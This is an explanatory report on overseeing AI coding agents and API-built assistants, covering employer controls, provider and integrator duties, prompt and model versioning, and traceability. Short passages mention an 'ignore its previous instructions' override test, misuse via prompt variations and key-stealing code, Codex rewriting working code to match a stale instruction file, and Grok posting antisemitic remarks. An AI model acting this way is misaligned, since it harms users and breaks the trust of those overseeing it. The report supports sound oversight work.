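When an agent changes many files, the reviewer gets the work already finished. To stop the double charge, the agent might alter the payment function, add a field to the database, change how long the shop waits before retrying and write new tests. The reviewer has to work out what the agent was trying to do before judging whether it succeeded, and also has to notice any file it should have changed but didn't. If the agent misunderstood the bug, its tests may repeat the misunderstanding and pass.

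An AI working inside a code editor may make large changes from short requests. In Cursor's benchmark, which uses tasks from the company's own engineers' sessions, the median solution changed 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks. The median request was 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055. An agent working from a short request has to make more decisions itself, and the reviewer then has to check decisions that the request didn't specify. These tasks were chosen for a test, so everyday changes may well be smaller.

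The sample task with the logs shows how a review could go wrong. The engineer suspected a bug in the code that retries failed operations, and the logs contained unrelated warnings, but the real cause was a fault in a tool that converts source code into the form that runs. An agent could have produced a tidy, plausible change to the retry code that didn't fix the problem.

Direct evidence on review effort is thin. *AI-driven Software Development* (Mandl and Mandl, 2026) cites work by Mozannar and colleagues on the mental effort of reading and checking AI suggestions. It also cites a randomised trial by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, in which experienced developers working on familiar projects took longer with AI than without it. METR's researchers attribute the slowdown partly to the time spent reviewing and correcting the output. Neither study compares single-line suggestions with changes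 to many files, or counts the defects that reviewers missed in each. Larger changes are very likely harder to review, but these studies do not show how much harder, or how many more mistakes get through.

### What an employer can control

VS Code lets developers install any extension unless their employer restricts them. An employer can use an allow-list to approve extensions by publisher, name or exact version, and the editor blocks the rest. VS Code's *Manage extensions in enterprise environments* notes that an approved extension keeps all its permissions and that the editor does not apply a list containing a syntax error. Microsoft advises administrators to check that a forbidden extension fails to install. Employers can also host approved extensions themselves in a private marketplace.

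An administrator can use Copilot's managed settings to remove the option that allows every action, require approval for certain commands and limit which outside tools the agent can connect to. Some of these controls stop working when the developer switches to another harness, even inside the same editor. VS Code can also run Anthropic's Claude harness and OpenAI's Codex harness, but neither can enforce Copilot's managed settings, so VS Code disables both by default when such settings apply. If an administrator permits them, their sessions run without Copilot's managed permission and sandbox controls.

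Other policies restrict less than their names suggest. For example, a policy meant to turn off agent mode removes the Agent option from a menu and blocks access to the agents window, but developers can still start a Copilot agent session another way.

An organisation can use GitHub to control which models Copilot offers. Setting only a default model is a weaker restriction, because developers can switch to another available model partway through a conversation.

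An isolated environment limits the damage when other controls fail. The agent may work in a sandbox that restricts what its commands can reach, or the developer may keep the whole project in a container or on a remote machine that holds none of their personal credentials. Administrators have to check the restrictions where the commands run, because a sandbox on the developer's laptop doesn't restrict an agent working on a remote server.

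Suppose the shop has set all this up in VS Code, and the developer installs an AI-first editor instead.

| Control set up for VS Code | After the developer switches editor |
|---|---|
| Extension allow-list | Stops working until the employer sets one up for the new editor |
| Copilot's managed settings | Still apply in other supported Copilot products, but not to the new editor's own agent |
| Model restrictions and content exclusions on GitHub | Still apply to Copilot, but not to the new editor's own AI service |
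| Container or remote machine | Keeps working if the new editor's agent runs inside it |

The new editor may offer equivalent controls, but the employer has to set them up. Devin Desktop, formerly Windsurf, supports an extension allow-list much like Microsoft's, but Devin Docs' *Enterprise Policies* warns that VS Code policies do not apply to Devin Desktop because the two editors read their policies from different places. Device-management products don't reliably extend VS Code policies to other editors. For example, the Windows policy for VS Code from the vendor Swif does not manage Cursor, while its *Apple VS Code Policy* can cover Cursor on a Mac.

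An employer that relies on editor settings also needs to control which editors its staff can install. Limits on what a developer's credentials can access are more durable because they apply in any editor.

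## Who is responsible for what when a company builds on an AI provider's API?

A company that builds on an API gets a model and has to supply most of the product around it. Suppose the online shop hires a small software firm to build a website assistant that answers questions about orders and returns, and the firm builds it on a model provider's API. Four parties affect what a customer reads: the provider, the firm (the integrator), the shop (the deploying organisation) and the customer (the end user).

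| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text of each request and reply as it processes them, but not who the end user is unless the integrator sends an identifier | The model, including when to retire a version, and the automatic checks on API traffic | A reply, one identified user's access or the integrator's whole account |
| Integrator | Every conversation and tool call, if it keeps logs | The system prompt, the choice of model, the tools and its own checks | A reply or tool call before it takes effect, or a user's access |
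| Deploying organisation | Its own business records and any conversations the integrator shares | The policies it supplies and any settings the integrator offers | The assistant on its website |
| End user | The conversation on screen | Their own messages | Their own use of the assistant |

One company can fill two of these roles, as the shop would if its own developers built the assistant. A cloud provider can also be a fifth party. If the firm buys access to Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic names Amazon as the data processor, so the shop would need to ask about Amazon's retention terms.

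### What the provider cannot see

A provider receives a great deal of text through its API but often can't tell how separate requests fit together. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. The researchers had Claude estimate how risky each call was, how independently the agent seemed to be acting and whether a person was involved, based on the system prompt and conversation history that came with the call. They had no reliable way to link requests into sessions, so they had to judge each call on its own. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, they could follow a session from start to finish.

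Suppose the shop's assistant looks up an order, reads the returns policy and then issues a refund. The sample might include only the third call. The history might show why the assistant acted, but Anthropic wouldn't know whether someone at the shop checks every refund before the money goes out, or whether the order was real or invented by the firm to test the assistant.

These gaps make the study's reassuring figures less certain. About 80% of the calls seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. But it also acknowledges that people may review an agent's work downstream, where it cannot observe them, so the true share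 could be higher than estimated.

The most alarming calls were hard to interpret. One of the highest-risk groups involved code disguised as ordinary features but meant to steal API keys, and Anthropic believes many calls of this kind came from security tests. Anthropic also could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place.

An integrator can give Anthropic some of the missing context by labelling requests with the customer they serve, who may be a person using the integrator's product or a company to which it resells access. Anthropic's *Create User Profile* describes this feature, which is optional and still in beta. Anthropic does not verify these details, according to its *User Profiles*. The labels group requests by customer, but they don't separate the tasks a customer may be running at once or show what happens after the model replies. Anthropic should be able to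 see more on Claude Managed Agents, a service that handles whole sessions, because it normally keeps the transcripts until the customer deletes them.

### What the integrator has to build

When the shop's developer asked ChatGPT about the payment bug, OpenAI had written the system prompt and saved the chat to the developer's account. With the API, the company building on it has to write the prompt, identify its users and save their conversations. The provider still checks the traffic for misuse. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* and Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* list what the two companies recommend adding, separate from any legal duties.

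OpenAI suggests using the prompt to keep an assistant on topic and to give it examples of good answers. This makes unwanted answers less likely but doesn't rule them out, so OpenAI also recommends trying to break the product, for instance by telling it to ignore its previous instructions.

Both companies suggest making users sign up and giving each one an identifier, which the integrator can pass on in scrambled form. This is optional, but if an integrator doesn't send identifiers, OpenAI may suspend its entire organisation when requests to OpenAI's most cyber-capable models look like preparation for an attack. Every shop using the firm's assistant could then lose it because of one user's requests. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that if the firm sends identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review.

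OpenAI can also block an identifier completely. At present, it may do this over suspicious biology or chemistry requests, and it has no way to lift the block. The block works only if the integrator stops the person from opening a new account.

The provider's records are a poor substitute for the integrator's own. OpenAI's audit logs for the API cover administrative changes, such as new users and keys, but not requests and replies. Its abuse-monitoring logs may contain requests and replies, but OpenAI keeps them for its own enforcement, usually for no more than 30 days. An integrator that may have to explain an answer months later needs to save its own copy of the conversation. Anthropic advises storing an identifier with each API call so that the integrator can find a particular exchange.

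OpenAI offers a free moderation service, which the integrator has to build into its product, and Anthropic provides extra filters on request. Both screen for harmful content, so they would probably not catch a false statement about delivery times.

Safeguards on tools don't automatically come with the API either. Codex, OpenAI's coding product, has its own sandbox, and OpenAI warns that the API's protections are different. If an integrator's agent can take sensitive security actions, OpenAI advises checking each tool call against what the agent is allowed to do and pausing doubtful ones for a person to approve. If the check stops working, the agent should not be able to act. A firm whose assistant can issue refunds would benefit from the same design.

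The integrator also has to handle incidents. OpenAI recommends giving users an easy way to report problems and having a person monitor the reports. Anthropic suggests warning, slowing down or suspending users who repeatedly break its rules. Under zero data retention, OpenAI makes its customers responsible for making sure their users follow its policies.

### A refund the shop does not offer

A customer wants to buy boots as a birthday present and asks the shop's AI assistant how long they have to return them. The shop allows 30 days, but the assistant promises a full refund within 90, so the customer buys the boots two months early. The boots don't fit, and the shop refuses to take them back.

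The provider was badly placed to prevent this. It could train a model that makes fewer mistakes, but it knows the shop's policy only if the firm includes the policy in the request. A check for cyberattacks is also unlikely to flag a polite answer about boots.

The firm had the most ways to prevent the error. It could have sent the customer to the best-matching support article instead of having the model compose an answer, as OpenAI suggests. It could also have tested the assistant with questions about returns, or had it pass any promise of money to an employee. The shop's job was to supply the current policy and try out the assistant before putting it on the website. The customer could have looked up the policy, but had no obvious reason to doubt the shop's assistant.

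The customer's screenshot would be good evidence of the promise but not of its cause. The shop may have supplied an old policy, the firm's software may have fetched the wrong page, or the model may have received the right policy and contradicted it. To find out which happened, someone would need the full request, including any policy text the firm sent. Two months later, only the firm is likely to have it, and only if it kept logs.

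In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a small-claims dispute of this kind. In November 2022, on the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. It also linked to a page with the opposite rule, that customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought tickets at full price, and the airline later refused the discount.

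Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money, so Rivers held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

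Moffatt's evidence of the promise was a screenshot, which they emailed to the airline 86 days after the chat. A log that a provider keeps for only 30 days would have expired by then. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot.

This ruling came from a tribunal, not a court, as Business Law Today points out. It settled only who owed the passenger money. No supplier was a party, so the tribunal did not consider whether one should share the cost. The chatbot also may not have used a language model. If a court applied the same reasoning to the boots, the shop would have to compensate the customer and then check whether its contract let it recover any of the money from the firm.

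### The dispute over closer monitoring

The argument for closer monitoring is that some deliberate misuse shows only across many requests, such as a cyberattack spread over several accounts. Another example, from Anthropic, is someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past a model's safety rules. A thief using a bank's stolen API key is also hard to detect without watching for unusual traffic. Anthropic reports substantial evidence of attempted misuse, including cases with stolen credentials, but its announcement gives no figures for how many attacks were caught with the help of retained data.

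OpenAI accepts the same argument. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, describes risks that emerge only over multiple interactions. The two companies disagreed mainly about whether the provider has to keep the data to detect these risks.

Many businesses objected to providers holding their data for reasons largely unrelated to model training. Some must follow rules about who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so even a careful reviewer at Anthropic might not be allowed to see them. If a provider stores the data, the company also has to disclose another vendor to its own customers and add that vendor to its contracts.

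In an August 2026 risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that its 30-day requirement would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI announced its alternative the next week. Willing reports that Anthropic softened its rule less than three months after introducing it.

Under Anthropic's replacement scheme, the customer's own staff investigate the alerts. This suits a bank whose API key has been stolen, but it is a weaker defence against a customer that is misusing the model, because that customer would be investigating itself. Anthropic keeps some control. According to its *Covered Models*, its real-time checks and enforcement still apply to customers with zero retention, and it can withdraw the arrangement.

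OpenAI can decide whether to act on the limited warning it receives under its own scheme. It also reserves the right to end zero retention for a particular customer on particular models, after giving written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that its automated checks flag.

The shop can't assume any of these privacy terms extend to its assistant. The temporary zero retention that Anthropic gives eligible customers is for their own internal business applications. A firm that sells assistants to shops would need separate terms with Anthropic to offer its customers the same option.

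## Can anyone tell which prompt and which model version was in use?

To find out why the shop's assistant promised a 90-day refund, the firm that built it would need to know how the assistant was set up that day. This requires prompt versioning, the practice of recording each change to prompts and related settings so that a past configuration can be identified and restored. An integrator can do this for everything it controls. A person using a chat page or a coding agent can often name the model but little else, and nobody outside the provider can be certain which model answered.

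### Six things to record

A model's name is useful only if it identifies a single version. A snapshot name, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, does this, but the provider can point an alias, such as gpt-4o, to a newer version. The system prompt and any instruction files (AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in a code repository) hold the standing instructions. Tool definitions describe the model's tools and how to call them. Reasoning effort sets how much reasoning the model does before it answers. The harness puts all of this together, so its version matters too.

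Who controls each item depends on the surface:

| Item | Web chat | Code editor | API | Agentic platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | Provider; the user picks a model name | Tool's maker; the developer picks from a menu | Integrator, until the provider retires it | Platform; the customer may pick a model name |
| System prompt | Provider | Tool's maker | Integrator | Platform, sometimes with the customer's additions |
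| Instruction files | Seldom used, though users may save personal instructions | The project's developers, plus each user's own file | Integrator, if it uses any | The project's developers |
| Tool definitions | Provider and the makers of connected apps | Tool's maker and the makers of added tools | Integrator | Platform and the makers of added tools |
| Reasoning effort | Provider's default, which some products let users change | Maker's default, which developers can often change | Integrator, or the provider's default | Platform's default, which customers can sometimes change |
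| Harness version | Provider | Tool's maker, though a developer or employer may be able to delay updates | Integrator | Platform |

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) tested seven Claude models through the chat page. The page showed no fixed version identifier, so they recorded the visible model name and the time. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspected that Anthropic had changed something without announcing it. But they had also seen the same prompt pass in one run and fail in another, so the failure may have been due to chance, and they could not tell which explanation was right from their notes.

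Even all six items leave something out, because a provider can change its safety filters, or the rules that route requests to different models, without changing the model's name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, point out that governance frameworks mostly concern changes to the model itself, while many changes happen in the system around it.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes to the software around the model.

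On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, and Anthropic's tests had shown only slightly lower intelligence at medium. A dialog in the product explained the change. Users could switch back, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent. The company restored the old default on 7 April.

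The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save money. The model's earlier reasoning normally stays in the context as a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent continued working with less and less record of its reasoning, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, in version 2.1.101.

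The third change came on 16 April with the release of Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. Anthropic added a limit to the system prompt of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. In one test, the limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April, in version 2.1.116.

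The causes were hard to find partly because the changes affected different users at different times and together looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic struggled to tell the early complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The bug appeared only in sessions left idle. Human and automated code review and several kinds of test missed it, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Finding its cause took more than a week. Anthropic says it will have more of its staff use the exact public version.

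The API was unaffected because all three changes were to what Claude Code sends with its requests: an effort setting, an instruction to discard old reasoning, and the text of the system prompt. An integrator with its own harness sends its own versions of these. But the changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, so an integrator that had built on it could have had the same problems.

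A developer who had recorded only "Opus 4.6" would have had the same record before and after each change. Staying on the older model didn't avoid the length limit, which Anthropic had written with Opus 4.7 in mind but also applied to Opus 4.6. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to apply model-specific changes only to the model they are meant for.

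### The harness version as a record

For Claude Code, the version number is a reasonable proxy for the system prompt. *Arbiter* (2026) describes an analysis of 49 sessions recorded between 3 and 7 March 2026. The prompt varied within a version only in details such as the date and the working folder, but it could change a great deal between versions. For example, a memory section that was absent from version 2.1.50 made up a quarter of the prompt in version 2.1.71. The default effort is a separate setting, however, and Anthropic changed it on the second day of the recordings.

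According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, Mistral tests alternative prompts for its Vibe agent from its own servers. Two developers with the same version of Vibe may therefore be working with different prompts.

The harness's effect is clearest when the model stays the same. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, on the same 50 bug-fixing tasks with one fixed model. The share of bugs fixed went up and down but did not improve significantly across releases, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) and tool calls. Whenever the researchers traced worse performance to a specific change, that change had passed the project's automated checks.

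The researchers also found that users who notice a decline usually blame the model, understandably, because the model's name is on the screen and the harness may update automatically. The five harnesses they surveyed averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, so a date may not be enough to identify the version in use. The detailed test covered only one harness, and others may have improved more.

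### The Grok bot and its published prompts

Anthropic had at least reviewed and tested its changes. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of xAI's Grok bot on the social network X without the review the company required. For several hours the bot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI called the change unauthorised but did not say who made it. In February xAI had blamed an employee for another prompt change, which briefly stopped Grok from naming Elon Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation.

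After the May incident, xAI promised to add extra checks on prompt changes, set up a 24-hour monitoring team, and publish its system prompts on GitHub. Publishing the prompts would let outsiders compare versions and notice a suspicious line.

The next incident tested that idea within two months. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On 8 July the bot posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison read the published prompt and guessed that the new line and a related one were to blame.

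xAI's explanation was different. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's statement that an update late on 7 July had brought a set of old, discarded instructions back into use for 16 hours. After experiments with the prompt, xAI blamed three lines, including one telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison then checked the published history and found that this line had never been in it. Anyone who had relied on the public record, as Willison first did, would have looked for the cause in the wrong text.

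A published prompt shows what the company chose to upload. It does not prove that the live system uses only that text, because other parts of the software can add instructions before the prompt reaches the model. It also leaves out the model version, the posts the bot reads as context, and the training that affects how readily a model follows a bad instruction. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a prompt change alone explained the bot's behaviour, since a small prompt change could not make other models behave the same way. Willison suggested that xAI update the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt goes live, which would at least keep the two versions the same.

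Publishing prompts is still useful. When xAI corrected two further faults in Grok 4 that July, Willison (2025) could link to the exact lines it had added, including one that told the model to give its own reasoned view instead of Musk's. xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI on GitHub, still lists a public repository of prompts for its chat assistant and the X bot. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for Claude's chat products, and Willison dates the archive back to July 2024. But the length limit of April 2026 was in Claude Code, a different product with a different prompt.

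### How integrators keep track

Integrators are in the best position to keep a complete record, but many don't. In *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025) scanned 200 open-source systems that call language models and found that 72 of them (36%) used at least one model name without a fixed version. They checked 23 such findings by hand, and 22 were correct. They did not estimate how many cases the scan missed, so the true share could be higher. All the systems were open source, so the results may not apply to commercial integrators, who may be more careful than volunteers.

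A model can change greatly while its alias stays the same. DeepSeek used the name deepseek-chat for several versions of its model from May 2024 onwards. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same alias, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

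Some providers make it hard to tell which model version was in use. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine used dated or versioned model names, but only five documented a snapshot that customers could pin, and only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias pointed to. None gave outsiders enough information to verify that the model answering requests was the one in its published safety tests.

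A snapshot name also doesn't guarantee that everything behind it stays the same. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that ordinary maintenance can alter the configuration while the provider still considers it the same model. Chishti and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic report on three bugs that degraded Claude Sonnet 4 with no change to the API. One bug misrouted up to 16% of requests.

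Integrators usually keep their prompts in the same version-control system as their code, which saves the old wording automatically, but the reason for a change tends to go unrecorded. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) found that only 204 of 931 commits (saved sets of changes) that changed a prompt, or 21.9%, mentioned the prompt change in the accompanying message. Some of those messages were as vague as "Tweak prompts". The study covers changes up to August 2024, before coding agents wrote many commit messages, so today's share may be quite different. In *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025), developers wanted to identify and return to the earlier versions that had worked best, and they improvised various ways to recover old attempts.

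A saved prompt is often only a template, with a gap that the software fills with text such as the returns policy when a customer asks a question. Version history shows the template but not the text that filled the gap, so the firm still needs its request logs.

### Instruction files in code repositories

Instruction files should be the easiest item to reconstruct, because the repository usually keeps their full history. These files are now common. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories in October 2026 and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file at the top level of 26.3%. Among the 89 most popular repositories, 59.6% had one. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 repositories where agents had already submitted work. It counted more file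 formats and found instruction files in 66.2% of the more popular half and 50.2% of the rest.

Estimates of how often these files change disagree:

| Where the files came from | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Popular, active public repositories (Zarzycki) | Developers edited 81.8% of instruction sets after creating them |
| 448 files in repositories where agents submit work (Shanto and colleagues) | 40.4% had only one recorded change |
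| 441 company repositories (an earlier study) | Developers never modified 73.8% of AI configuration files |

Xu and Wu (2026) cite the last figure as background in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. The findings probably disagree partly because the methods differ. Zarzycki used each file's own history, while Shanto and colleagues counted changes in a collection of agents' pull requests and would have missed edits made elsewhere. Busy public projects may also maintain their files better than companies do. An unedited file can still be accurate, but in another study that Xu and Wu cite, 23% of 356 public repositories had instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed.

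Xu and Wu tested what agents do with an outdated instruction file. They built 40 small Python projects in which the file prescribed one convention and all the existing code followed another, then had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex add a feature to each. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex also rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

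The researchers attribute this to a defence against prompt injection, in which developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output. The harness delivers the instruction file as an instruction, but the model sees the code only as output from a file-reading tool, so an outdated line in the file takes priority over the code it once described.

Xu and Wu added one sentence telling the agent to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation, which raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. The code was always right in the projects they tested, but a team that had just adopted a new convention, and had so far changed only its instruction file, would get the wrong result from the same sentence. They put the sentence in the user's personal instruction file, which is outside the repository. Two developers with different personal files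 could therefore run the same agent on the same code and get different results, and the project's history would not show why.

Different agents may also read different files. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of matching sections from repositories with instruction files in more than one format, and judged that 16.1% of the pairs would lead agents to behave differently. In Dawarich, a location-tracking application, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md specified different tools for checking JavaScript formatting. The files an agent reads can also depend on its version. Claude Code added support for AGENTS.md in version 2.1.277, on 18 September 2026, so an update could change its instructions without anyone editing the repository.

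The evidence on whether instruction files help is mixed. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues in which automatically generated files did not improve agents' success and human-written ones helped only slightly. Zarzycki describes the controlled studies as mixed on both success and cost, and mentions one in which random rules helped as much as carefully chosen ones.

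Cai and colleagues' own result is more favourable. In their study of 160 rule changes in AI-first editors, projects' compliance with the changed rule rose from 49% to 72%. But developers who rewrite a rule may well correct the code themselves at the same time, and complying with a rule is different from completing the task. It seems reasonable to keep these files short and current, and to record which version an agent used, without expecting much improvement from them.

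### Measuring how much an update changes

When the firm behind the shop's assistant moves to a new model or prompt, it needs to know what will be different. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a simple measure of drift, D, as the probability that two versions of a system give different outcomes on the same request:

D = P(g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x))

Here x is a request drawn from those the system normally receives, and g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the outcomes the old and new versions choose. For the assistant, the outcomes might be to answer, to pass the customer to an employee or to start a refund.

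Suppose the firm runs 500 saved requests through both versions and the outcome changes for 20. The estimate of D is 20/500, or 4%. An employee judges that 12 of the 20 outcomes got worse and 8 got better. The net loss is only 4 requests in 500, or 0.8%, so an overall score would barely change even though 20 outcomes did.

The 12 to 8 split is weak evidence that the new version is worse overall. If changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about half the time. The individual cases matter more. If one of the 12 is a refund that the old version would have passed to an employee, the firm has good reason to hold the update back, regardless of how the new version does on average.

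Some of the 20 may not be due to the update, because a model can give different outcomes when asked the same thing twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites 2023 tests by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which two OpenAI models gave a different outcome on a repeat run 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. On 500 requests, that would be 14 or 35 changes without any update. The firm should run the old version twice and use the number of differences as its baseline.

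D also misses changes within an outcome. If the old version's answer gives customers 30 days to return boots and the new version's answer gives them 90, D counts no change because both versions answered. Abbas and colleagues recommend scoring the correctness of answers separately.

Chishti and colleagues suggest using such tests to screen updates. The integrator sets a threshold for each kind of risk, such as a 95% pass rate for database code and no security violations, and reviews any update that falls short before adopting it. Separate thresholds prevent a gain in one area from hiding a failure in another.

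A gate works only if the integrator knows an update is coming. To catch unannounced updates, the integrator can send the same test requests at regular intervals. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes a cheaper method, which uses inputs chosen so that even a tiny change to the model noticeably alters the response. In the paper's tests, it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method that needs no inside access to the model. This kind of alarm shows that something has changed, but the integrator still has to work out what.

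### When the provider retires a snapshot

Pinning a snapshot gives the firm time to run these tests before it switches. The firm cannot delay the switch forever, because the model runs on the provider's machines and the firm loses access once the provider retires the snapshot.

A firm that stays on one snapshot until the day it is retired may also have to absorb several versions' worth of changes at once, and by a deadline. It may need to rewrite its prompt too, since models respond differently to the same instructions. Anthropic spends time before each release adjusting Claude Code to the new model, and such adjustments can go wrong even at the company that trained the model, as the length limit did.

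If a customer complains about the 90-day promise after the provider has retired the snapshot, the firm can still identify the configuration from its records, but nobody outside the provider can run it again to see whether the mistake recurs. The firm would have to rely on the requests, replies and test results it saved at the time. An integrator that needs to rerun old cases for years could use an open model on its own machines and decide when to retire each version, but it would have to maintain and secure the model itself.

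## Can an output or action be traced to the people and systems behind it?

Traceability is the ability to connect an output or action to the person, model, instructions and steps that produced it. A record of the model and prompt does not show who asked for the work or what the agent did to complete it. If the payment fix goes live and the shop starts rejecting genuine repeat orders, the shop will need to find out who authorised the change, what produced it and which steps the agent took.

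A log can identify some of the people and systems behind a change and omit others. A project's history in Git, the version-control system most programmers use, may list the developer as the author and omit the agent. A credit line such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude" reveals the agent but not who gave it the task. A session log may list every command, but under an automation account that a dozen employees share. Even a log that names the requester may not show what that person authorised. For example, a developer who asks an agent to stop customers being charged twice hasn't necessarily agreed to a new database field that the agent adds as part of the fix.

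### A trace record for the payment fix

Suppose a cloud agent fixes the bug from the developer's report. A record that covers all three points might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Example | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | The developer's staff account, 10:02 | Who authorised the work |
| Task and limits | Stop double charges after a dropped connection; may edit payment code, may not put it live | Who authorised the work, and how far |
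| Approver | A named colleague, who accepted the pull request at 15:40 | Who authorised the result |
| Agent identity | Repair agent, acting for the developer | Who authorised the work and what produced it |
| Model and harness | Exact model snapshot and harness version | What produced it |
| Instructions | Saved versions of the system prompt and AGENTS.md | What produced it |
| Material read | The payment function, the retry code, 40 lines of the payment log | Steps taken |
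| Tool calls | Ran tests (two failed), edited two files, ran tests again (all passed), each with a time and result | Steps taken |
| Permission decisions | The harness refused a request to read the live customer database | Steps taken |
| Stated reason | "Retries did not reuse the original payment's identifier" | The agent's own account of why |
| Output | Commit identifier, file name, lines 42–67 | Which code the record describes |
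| Integrity check | A fingerprint of this record and the one before it | Whether someone has altered the log |

The task field shows whether the agent went beyond its instructions or the developer asked for the wrong thing. The list of material read can show why the agent misdiagnosed a problem, for instance if it never opened the retry code. Without the output field, the shop could have no quick way to find which of a thousand logged sessions produced a faulty line.

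### What survives by default

Few products keep all of this unless someone configures them to. The table below gives typical defaults. It omits the approver because pull request reviews, if the team uses them, record that person's name on any surface.

| Field | Web chat | Editor plugin | AI-first editor | API | Agentic platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | In the chat account, but not in the code | The commit names the developer | The commit names the developer | Only if the integrator records it | Usually in the session; the commit may name only a bot |
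| Use of AI | Lost when the user pastes the answer | Varies: Claude Code adds a credit line, Copilot in VS Code does not | Cursor adds a credit line, which users can turn off | Only if the integrator records it | Usually a bot account, branch name or credit line |
| Model snapshot and instructions | No | Seldom complete | Seldom complete | Only if the integrator saves them | Partly, in the platform's records |
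| Steps taken | The conversation, until someone deletes it | None for suggested lines; agent sessions may stay on the developer's machine | Session history, on the machine or with the editor's maker | Only if the integrator logs them | In the platform's session log |
| Link from code to session | No | Seldom | Seldom | Only if the integrator builds one | Sometimes, in the pull request |

Researchers depend on the same traces to find agents' work. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) collected 456,535 pull requests by coding agents. It found them by searching for Devin's bot account and for the names that Codex, Copilot and Cursor use for branches (separate lines of work in a repository). Claude Code works under the developer's own account, so the study had to search for its credit line instead. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) reports that some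 pull requests also link to the agent's session, but the link helps only while the platform keeps the session and the reader has access to it.

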